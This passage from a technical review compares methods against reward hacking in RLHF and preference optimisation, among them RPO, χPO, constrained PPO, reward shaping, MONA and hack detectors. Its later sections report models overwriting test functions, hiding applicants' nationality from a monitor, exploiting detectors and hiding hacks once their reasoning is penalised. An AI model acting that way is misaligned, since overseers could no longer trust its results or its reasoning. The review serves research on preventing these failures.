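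The tested method also differs slightly from the one in the theorem. Huang and colleagues found the link unstable, so they replaced $z$ with $z^\alpha$, multiplied the logarithm by a factor $\gamma$, and searched over two values of each. They did no corresponding search for DPO. The published settings appear to list $1+\alpha$ rather than $\alpha$. If so, only the run with $\lambda=0.05$ and two passes used the full chi-squared link, and the others used $z^{1/4}$. This is a weaker penalty, for which they expect a similar guarantee with a slower rate.

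The code caps the term $z^\alpha$ at $e^{20}$. With $\lambda=0.05$, implied rewards can therefore reach about 24 million, so the cap prevents numerical errors but doesn't keep $V_{\max}$ small enough for a useful bound.

### Regularised preference optimisation

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, keep the DPO loss and add an imitation loss, which rewards the model for giving high probability to the preferred answers in the data. They call the method regularised preference optimisation (RPO). It minimises

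$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)-\eta\lambda\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}[\log\pi(y)],$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the source of the answers to imitate and $\eta$ sets the strength of the pessimism.

The imitation loss comes from a max-min problem:

1. For each policy $\pi$, an adversary chooses the reward function $r$ that minimises the preference loss plus $\eta\big(\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[r]-\lambda D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)$. The adversary therefore makes the policy look bad compared with the baseline, but pays for contradicting the data.
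2. The learner looks for the policy with the highest value after the adversary's choice.
3. If the set of reward functions is convex, the learner and the adversary can move in the opposite order. For each reward function, the best policy is then the KL optimum, and its value before multiplying by $\eta$ is $\lambda\log Z-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[r]$.
4. Writing $r$ as the reward implied by that policy cancels $\lambda\log Z$ and leaves $-\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[\log\pi]$ plus a constant. This is the imitation loss.

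When the data don't cover an answer, a wrongly high reward for it would raise the policy's value and barely worsen the fit, so the adversary chooses a lower reward. If C is missing from the three-action data, the preferred actions are all A or B, and the imitation loss is lowest for a policy that never picks C. Adding this loss therefore favours that policy among those that DPO's loss scores equally.

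With suitable coefficients, Liu, Lu and colleagues prove that the shortfall against a comparison policy $\pi^*$ is, with high probability, at most of order

$$\frac{(1+e^{R_{\max}})^2\,(C^2+1)\sqrt{\log(N_{\mathcal R}/\delta)}+D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sqrt n},$$

where $N_{\mathcal R}$ measures the size of the set of reward functions. Their coefficient $C$ compares the reward error under $\pi^*$ with the error on the data. If the baseline and the data both come from the reference policy, $C^2$ is at most $C_{\pi^*}$, so the bound depends on coverage in the same way as χPO's bound with an untuned coefficient.

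RPO can fail without convexity. In the four-action example, the two possible reward functions lead to policies that give the reference policy's answers the same average log-probability. The imitation loss is therefore the same for both, and RPO can make the same mistake as DPO. If RPO could also choose the average of the two reward functions, both rare actions would get middling rewards and the learner would choose the safe action. Huang and colleagues use the two-prompt version to prove that, without convexity, RPO has no guarantee based on a single policy's coverage. They also argue that language models do not satisfy the convexity condition.

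### The RPO experiments

Liu, Lu and colleagues tested RPO on two models with about 7 billion parameters each. They trained the Mistral-based model on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with about 60,000 prompts, and the Gemma-based model on a mixed dataset of about 7,000 comparisons. GPT-4 judged 150 pairs of answers for each win rate in the first three rows. AlpacaEval 2.0 gives a win rate, adjusted for answer length, against a version of GPT-4, and MT-Bench gives a score from 1 to 10.

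| Measure | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| RPO against DPO | 56.0% | 54.0% |
| RPO against the starting model | 79.0% | 71.7% |
| DPO against the starting model | 77.3% | 67.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, RPO / DPO | 23.28% / 21.15% | 15.51% / 15.36% |
| MT-Bench, RPO / DPO | 7.381 / 7.278 | 7.916 / 7.688 |

RPO is ahead on every measure, but mostly by small amounts. With 150 pairs, a win rate has a standard error of about four percentage points, so neither direct comparison with DPO is clearly different from a tie. The training settings also list only one seed.

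DPO greatly improved both starting models, so there was no reward hacking in Laidlaw's sense for RPO to prevent. Liu, Lu and colleagues instead treat a falling probability of the preferred answers as a sign of over-optimisation, and report that this probability stayed notably higher with RPO. That result was almost certain, because RPO's imitation loss directly raises the probability. A falling probability is also an unreliable sign of over-optimisation, since Rafailov and colleagues found that the win rate at first improved as the probability fell.

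### Later comparisons

A later test reversed RPO's small lead. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) used the same Gemma starting model and dataset to compare DPO with a pessimistic version that appears to be RPO. The pessimistic version had a length-adjusted win rate of 5.50%, compared with 6.29% for DPO. A version that corrected only for length reached 7.30%, and the paper's own combined method reached 7.61%. These differences are also small, and the comparison comes from developers of a competing method, but the two studies together give little reason to expect a reliable gain from RPO on this dataset.

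DPO's sensitivity to its settings also appears in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025). With Llama3-8B and a coefficient of 0.01, DPO had the highest win rate in the comparison, 64.5%, against 63.4% for the paper's own method. In another setting, DPO's win rates were very low, and those of a related method, SimPO, fell from about 37% to between 5% and 20%. In the χPO experiments, DPO was likewise competitive at a good setting and failed badly at others.

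Win rates also depend on the judge. *LSC-DPO* (2026) re-tested published Llama3-8B models on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, with updated judging. Every model trained with preference optimisation, including DPO and IPO, scored below the supervised model it started from. The same methods had scored well on AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench, the benchmarks used in the RPO experiments. If the updated judging is accurate, the low scores reflect reward hacking that the earlier benchmarks did not detect.

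### Whether the tests vary coverage

According to the theorems, pessimism helps most when the data cover a good policy but not the bad ones that training might reach. Neither main experiment varies coverage on its own. Huang and colleagues change the coefficient and the number of passes, which affects the optimisation pressure but not the data. Liu, Lu and colleagues use two datasets, but each has its own starting model, and they don't measure how well either dataset covers any policy.

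The χPO theorem assumes that the reference policy generated the answers people compared. This isn't true in the χPO experiment, because the summarisation dataset dates from 2020 and the reference policy is a Pythia model, which dates from 2023. The coverage coefficient therefore doesn't describe the experiment's data, and staying close to the reference policy doesn't guarantee that the data cover the new behaviour.

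In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), Barla, Nevali and colleagues train several DPO-type policies on separate parts of the data and combine them in a way that favours answers on which the policies agree. Their guarantee requires the data to cover only one good policy, but they prove it only for problems small enough to list every answer in a table. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) instead reweights the fixed data to resemble the current policy's answers, and reports better results than other regularisation methods. Because reweighting only changes the proportions of answers already in the data, it cannot supply missing ones.

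A direct test would keep the number of comparisons fixed but replace more and more of those that involve one kind of answer with others that don't. If coverage explains the gains, the gap between DPO and the pessimistic methods should widen as those answers disappear.

Online training changes coverage because the current policy generates the answers for each new round of comparisons. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that, with large enough batches, each update of online DPO improves coverage for the next round, which reduces that round's error. Online methods have also beaten offline ones in many experiments, but coverage may not be the main reason. In controlled experiments, *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) found that a key factor was the explicit preference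 model that iterative methods add to label new answers.

Such a model also brings back the original problem. According to *Ultra-DPO* (2026), the objective of online DPO with proxy labels approaches that of ordinary RLHF as the sampled answers come to cover everything the policy might write. In the three-action problem, a proxy that gives 3 points to C would usually label C as preferred, so each new round of comparisons would reinforce the error.

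## Capped rewards, short horizons and penalties for detected shortcuts

Another group of methods leaves the proxy's errors in place and limits how much reward an agent can collect by exploiting them. Constrained RLHF stops optimising a reward once it reaches a target, and bounded reward shaping makes a very high score worth little more than a good one. Myopic training stops later rewards from reinforcing the earlier actions that led to them. Other methods penalise or discard answers when a detector flags a shortcut.

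The theorems for constrained RLHF, bounded shaping and myopic training concern convergence, variance and incentives, but none of them bounds the true reward when the proxy is wrong. The evidence for the detector-based methods is entirely empirical.

### Training towards a target

Developers often build a proxy from several components, each of which measures one aspect of an answer. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, define a component's proxy point as the value beyond which raising it further lowers the true reward. Their best method, ξ-PPO, looks for the policy closest to the reference policy that reaches every proxy point exactly:

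$$\max_\pi\;-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi,\tilde R_i)=\theta_i\ \text{ for every component } i,$$

where $\tilde R_i$ is a component and $\theta_i$ is its proxy point. The algorithm gives each component a weight $\xi_i$, which it learns during training:

1. Sample answers from the current policy and measure the return on each component.
2. Raise a component's weight if its return is below the target, and lower it if the return is above.
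3. Update the policy with PPO, using the negative KL and the weighted components as the reward.

The weights range from −1 to 1, so a component that overshoots its target can get a negative weight, and training then pushes it back down. A variant called μ-PPO only requires each component to reach at least its target and keeps the weights between 0 and 1.

If we ignore discounting and the limits on the weights, the exact solution is $\pi\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\sum_i c_i\tilde R_i}$ for some constants $c_i$, which is the KL optimum for one particular weighting of the components. With a single component, constrained training can therefore reach only policies that training with a well-chosen KL coefficient would also reach. In the three-action problem, the best target for the proxy is about 0.607, which gives the same peak true reward as before, 0.460. A target 10% higher lowers the true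 reward to 0.450, and one 20% higher lowers it to 0.42, below the reference policy's 0.445.

The method is more useful when the reward has several components, because it sets their weights automatically. Moskovitz and colleagues note that the average of the algorithm's policies would converge to the solution if the algorithm could adjust the occupancy measure directly, which isn't possible with neural networks. Even a policy that meets its targets can perform badly if the targets are poorly chosen.

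### Finding the targets

Moskovitz and colleagues tested the approach on GPT-2, a small language model, which had to write the next line of everyday conversations. The proxy reward had two components. One was METEOR, which measures how closely the wording matches the line a person wrote. The other scored whether the line had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers used the average of several other automatic measures of vocabulary and diversity as the true reward.

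To find the proxy points, they trained policies on each component alone, without a KL penalty, and recorded the evaluation score during training. They then fitted a surface to the evaluation score as a function of both components and took its highest point. Because the components are correlated, this joint point differed from the two proxy points found separately, and training towards it worked better.

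With these targets, ξ-PPO and μ-PPO both reached higher evaluation scores than PPO with fixed weights and a KL penalty. The comparison is reasonably fair, since the fixed weights were the best from ten trial runs and the search for proxy points also took ten runs. When training lasted three times as long, ξ-PPO sustained its performance better than PPO, though this test had only three seeds. Targets 10% too low made the score level off early, while targets 10% too high led to over-optimisation.

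The method therefore needs the true reward, or a good substitute, to set its targets. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the amount of training required with a search procedure that adjusts the targets within a single run. It used 256,000 training steps, compared with about 1.4 million for ten trial runs and a final one, and still got good scores. However, they point out that the range of workable targets was small, so the search may have started near a good pair. For their later comparison of methods, Dai and colleagues adapted the approach to a single learned reward model. They used a gold model to estimate the cap in several unpenalised runs, then chose the most cautious value.

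A designer who can run such checks could also use them to choose a KL coefficient or a stopping point. The experiment supports constrained training as a way to balance several rewards, but it is of little use to someone who has no measure of the true reward.

### Rewards that level off

Bounded shaping sets its cap without consulting the true reward. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend a reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares each answer $y$ with $M$ answers from the reference policy and replaces its proxy score with

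$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(\tilde R(y)-\tilde R(y_{\text{ref}}^m)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, the S-shaped function in the DPO loss. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the result is the average probability that the reward model prefers the new answer to a reference answer. It always lies between 0 and 1. An answer that already beats the reference by a wide margin gains almost nothing from a still higher score.

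PAR keeps proxy scores in the same order when the answers are compared with the same reference answers. In the three-action problem, averaging over the reference policy changes the scores of A, B and C from 0, 1 and 3 to 0.38, 0.61 and 0.91. The best policy still always picks C if there is no KL penalty. When a KL penalty is used, PAR raises the highest true reward achievable with any coefficient from 0.460 to 0.489, because it shrinks C's lead over B relative to B's lead over A.

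Shaping also makes the KL penalty relatively stronger. In this example, the raw proxy leads to reward hacking at any KL coefficient below about 2.2. With PAR, the limit is 0.24, about nine times lower. Most of the difference comes from scale, since PAR makes the gap between the highest and lowest scores 5.6 times smaller. An engineer could get that part of the benefit by raising the KL coefficient instead.

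To explain why capping rewards makes training more stable, Fu and colleagues prove that the variance of the return is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ if every reward stays between −1 and 1. PPO uses a critic, a second network that predicts future reward, and very large rewards make it harder to train. But with the experiments' discount factor of 0.999, the bound is a million, while the variance of a single reward between 0 and 1 is at most 0.25. The theorem is correct but explains little about stability, and it doesn't involve the true reward.

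### Tests of bounded shaping

In the main experiment, Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, with PPO and a KL coefficient of 0.005. The table shows win rates against the starting model, adjusted for length and judged by the language model DeepSeek-V3, together with MT-Bench scores:

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 4.56 |
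| Raw proxy | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Divided by its running standard deviation, after subtracting the mean | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0% | 1.26 |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Weight-averaged reward models (WARM) | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Rescaled to between 0 and 1 (min–max) | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Training on the raw proxy ruined the model, which in one answer strung aerospace terms together into meaningless sentences. PAR and several alternatives prevented this damage. Clipping failed, probably because its ceiling follows the running mean and so rises with the policy's scores.

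Min–max scaling is the best clue to why PAR works. It rescales rewards linearly, so it has the same effect as a larger KL coefficient, apart from changes in the running minimum and maximum. Yet it came within four percentage points of PAR. Fu and colleagues also found that raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 on the raw proxy improved the win rate. A stronger KL penalty might therefore have achieved much of PAR's gain in the table. The S-shape seems to matter more in long runs, since performance declined during a second pass through the data with min–max scaling and WARM but not with PAR.

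The results also depend on the training algorithm. On a second dialogue dataset, PPO on the raw proxy drove the win rate of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model to zero, while training with PAR stayed stable. PAR helped less under GRPO, which has no critic. For Llama3.1-8B, the win rate under GRPO fell from about 68% to 52% with the raw proxy and ended near 62% with PAR. For Qwen3-4B, the final win rate was slightly higher with the raw proxy (84%) than with PAR (81%). A likely reason PAR helped less is that GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which undoes most of PAR's reward compression.

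PAR hardly raises the best win rate reached during training, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge. Instead, it keeps the win rate high for longer, so the choice of stopping point matters less. They suggest stopping when the shaped reward levels off, which needs no outside evaluation. This worked in their experiments, but only because the reward model's preferences tracked the judge's until they reached about 80%. If a reward model went wrong earlier, this stopping rule would not detect it. DPO, which needs no separate reward model, matched or beat PAR in several comparisons on the second dataset.

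*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from April 2026, also lists bounding and reshaping the reward among the ways to stop strong optimisation from turning small flaws in a proxy into systematic exploitation.

### Optimising one step at a time

Some hacks take several steps, with an early action setting up a reward that arrives later. Ordinary reinforcement learning can find such plans because it credits each action with all the reward that follows. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the credit for later rewards. Their method's full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and at each step $i$ it maximises only

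$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i).$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is approval from an overseer, a person or another model, who judges how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look useful to the overseer in advance. The overseer must not base the approval on what happens after the action.

In a loan task from the paper, the agent first rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalises any mention of it. The agent then reads only the rewritten version and accepts or rejects the application. In this artificial dataset, the applicant's cash flow predicts the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicts it every time. If a correct decision earns one point, hiding a clue to nationality in the rewrite can raise the later reward by 0.3 points on average.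 Ordinary reinforcement learning credits that gain to the rewrite. MONA rewards the rewrite only through the monitor's score, so the agent gets no extra reward for hiding a clue.

Farquhar and colleagues state this as a theorem about causal diagrams. An agent has an incentive to control something if a causal path leads from its action through that thing to its reward. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state and reward, whereas under MONA they run only through the current state, the immediate reward and the approval.

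The theorem covers what training encourages, but an agent may still hack for other reasons. For example, it could happen to carry out the first half of a hack because that half also looks good in the short term. The paper's "No Guarantees" appendix includes a small problem where planning one step ahead earns 91 points and planning two steps ahead earns −91, so a longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward.

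Two further theorems apply when the approval equals the future return of some expert policy. Exact MONA then does at least as well as the expert, and it is optimal if the expert is. Both results concern performance on the environment's reward. When that reward is a proxy, an optimal expert exploits it, and approval based on the expert's future return would encourage the agent to do the same.

MONA makes no difference in the three-action problem, which has only one step. An agent trained with MONA would still pick C unless the overseer's approval for C was more than 2 points below its approval for B. Farquhar and colleagues state that the method cannot stop single-step hacks.

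### MONA's experiments

| Environment | The hack | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then code that passes them | Tests that are correct but far too easy | High measured reward, poor results on held-out tests | Lower measured reward, better results on held-out tests |
| Loan decisions | Hide nationality in the rewritten application | Higher score than a fair decision-maker could reach | About the best score possible without nationality |
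| Gridworld with a camera | Block the camera, then push in two boxes for two rewards | Hacks when the planning horizon is long | Pushes in one box, as intended |

The first two environments use Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, with ten seeds for the coding task and five for the loan task. Both training methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps, which makes the comparison unusually well controlled. To test the mechanism directly in the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary agent's score dropped sharply, while MONA's hardly changed.

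The source of the approval matters as much as the short horizon. In another loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model completed the task after each rewrite, and the result served as the approval. The model trained with MONA then learned again to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, because the frozen model picked up on that tone. In the gridworld, the approval came from the value function of a policy that already behaved as intended. This approval prevented the hack, but a designer rarely has such a policy. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, some planning horizon still gave good behaviour, although the best one was sometimes longer than one step.

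It is hard to judge from these tasks how much performance MONA gives up. It never earns more measured reward than exact ordinary training, and in the loan task the gap equals the whole advantage of using nationality. That reward was undesirable anyway, and in the coding task MONA did better on the true measure. MONA would lose desirable performance where the best strategy looks wrong to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program whose 37th move in one game baffled experts before they recognised it as brilliant. MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move.

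The two language-model tasks also have only two steps each, and the researchers designed them to produce multi-step hacks. They built another environment where two agents bid in auctions and could profit by colluding, but the agents never settled on collusion under ordinary training, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent. The researchers present MONA as a method to develop for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate, and do not recommend it for current systems.

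### Penalties and screening in coding tasks

A simpler approach is to detect hacks during training and stop them from increasing the reward. In December 2025, the developers of the LeetCode environment with the planted loophole published a comparison of such methods. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 200 steps, sampling 16 answers per problem, and ran each method with three seeds. As before, the model could pass by overwriting the function that tests its code.

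They compared two responses to a flagged answer. A penalty subtracts as much reward as a correct solution earns. Screening removes the answer from the batch, so it has no direct effect on the update. Both depend on a detector, and there were several:

- the full set of original tests, which identifies hacks perfectly
- the same tests with some labels deliberately flipped, to give an accuracy of 90% or 70%
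- a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations
- a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads the answer

Without any intervention, the model hacked in 79% of its answers. With perfect detection, the penalty reduced this to about 0% and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Models trained with either method also solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole, which the developers could not explain. Some hacking remained under screening because the detector did not flag correct solutions that also overwrote the test function. Overwriting therefore continued to become more common, including in some incorrect solutions.

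Penalties generally reduced hacking more when detectors made mistakes. A short calculation shows why. Suppose a hack earns $G$ more than an honest answer before any penalty, and the detector flags a share $p$ of hacks and a share $f$ of honest answers. A penalty of size $k$ makes the hack unprofitable on average only if

$$k\,(p-f)>G.$$

In the three-action problem, C earns 2 points more than B. With a penalty of 3, a detector that is right 90% of the time about every action lowers C's expected reward relative to B's by $3\times0.8=2.4$, which is enough to remove C's advantage. A detector with 70% accuracy lowers it by only 1.2, so the policy still learns to pick C. Screening has no such threshold, because any C that the detector misses keeps its full 3 points. With enough training, the policy would learn to pick C even if the detector missed only one hack in a hundred.

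The same formula shows a weakness in the coding experiment. Before any penalty, a hack earns no more than a correct solution, so any detector better than chance gives the correct solution a higher average reward. But on a problem the model cannot solve, an honest attempt earns nothing, so $G$ equals the full reward for a correct solution. The penalty was the same size, so only a perfect detector could fully remove the incentive to hack. With a 90% accurate detector, a hack earned on average 0.2 more than an honest failure, on a scale where a correct solution earns 1. One of the three runs with this detector ended in widespread hacking, after missed hacks briefly earned more than the average answer. Hacking averaged 15% across the three runs.

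### The cost of an inaccurate detector

Detector accuracy affected coding performance more clearly than it affected hacking. Across all runs, its correlation with final coding performance was 0.83 for screening and 0.75 for penalties. At equal accuracy, screened models performed 2.3% better. Penalising a legitimate answer by mistake trains the model to avoid whatever that answer contained, whereas screening it out only discards it.

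The clearest example is the judge, which caught roughly 85% to 95% of hacks but had an overall accuracy of only about 50% during training. When hacks were rare, it therefore flagged around half of the honest answers. Using the judge for a penalty still suppressed hacking, but it reduced coding performance considerably. Using it for screening also reduced performance, and the model learned to hack in two of the three runs.

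Accuracy alone did not predict which runs would fail. The probe was right only about 80% of the time during penalty training, yet none of its three penalty runs learned to hack, a better result than with the 90% detector. That detector's errors came from flipping labels at random, so every type of hack sometimes escaped it. The probe may also have reacted to earlier signs of hacking, but the developers did not establish this.

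Penalties may work better than screening, but these results do not establish it. Hacking rose above 20% in four of 15 screening runs and one of 15 penalty runs, with five detectors and three seeds per detector for each method. Chance would produce a difference at least that large about a third of the time. Most runs also ended with either almost no hacking or a great deal of it, so averages over three seeds can be misleading.

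In some failed runs, the model appeared to learn to exploit flaws in the detector, so a detector that is accurate before training may be less accurate by the end. The best results also depended on the true reward, because the perfect detector is the full set of tests. The developers also trained the probe on labelled hacks.

Inoculation prompting needs no detector. During training, developers use a system prompt to tell the model that hacking is acceptable or even wanted, then remove the prompt for evaluation. They hope the model will connect hacking with the prompt instead of learning it as a general habit. In the LeetCode environment, this gave modest protection on the whole, but without the prompt, models from some runs hacked little and models from others hacked almost all the time. The prompt that protected best described the loophole explicitly, but it also reduced coding performance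 most.

No theorem predicts when a penalty or a prompt will work. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it in several reinforcement learning set-ups. Such measurements could help explain why some penalised runs fail while others with the same settings succeed.

### When training hides the shortcut

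The coding benchmark could check its detectors against the full tests. Without such a check, training can appear to reduce hacking while hacking gets worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that put direct training pressure on the model's written reasoning. Language about hacking became 61% less frequent during training, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

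If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. The 61% fall is much larger because it counts words, and the model could mention a hack in fewer words. A developer who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement.

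In a comparable run without this pressure, language about hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence, though from one pair of runs, that the pressure caused the silence. The comparison doesn't show that the pressure caused the 26% increase, which could have happened anyway as the model learned to exploit the task.

A penalty on the solution itself is less likely to have this effect, since a solution has to contain the hack in some form. But a model can conceal a shortcut even when it isn't penalised for mentioning it. In one loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality. It still left nationality out of its summaries and passed the information on in hidden form, probably because the original model already tended to avoid the subject. In the normal version of the experiment,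 the monitor's score was also close to perfect, and only changing the nationality on the applications revealed that the agent was using it.
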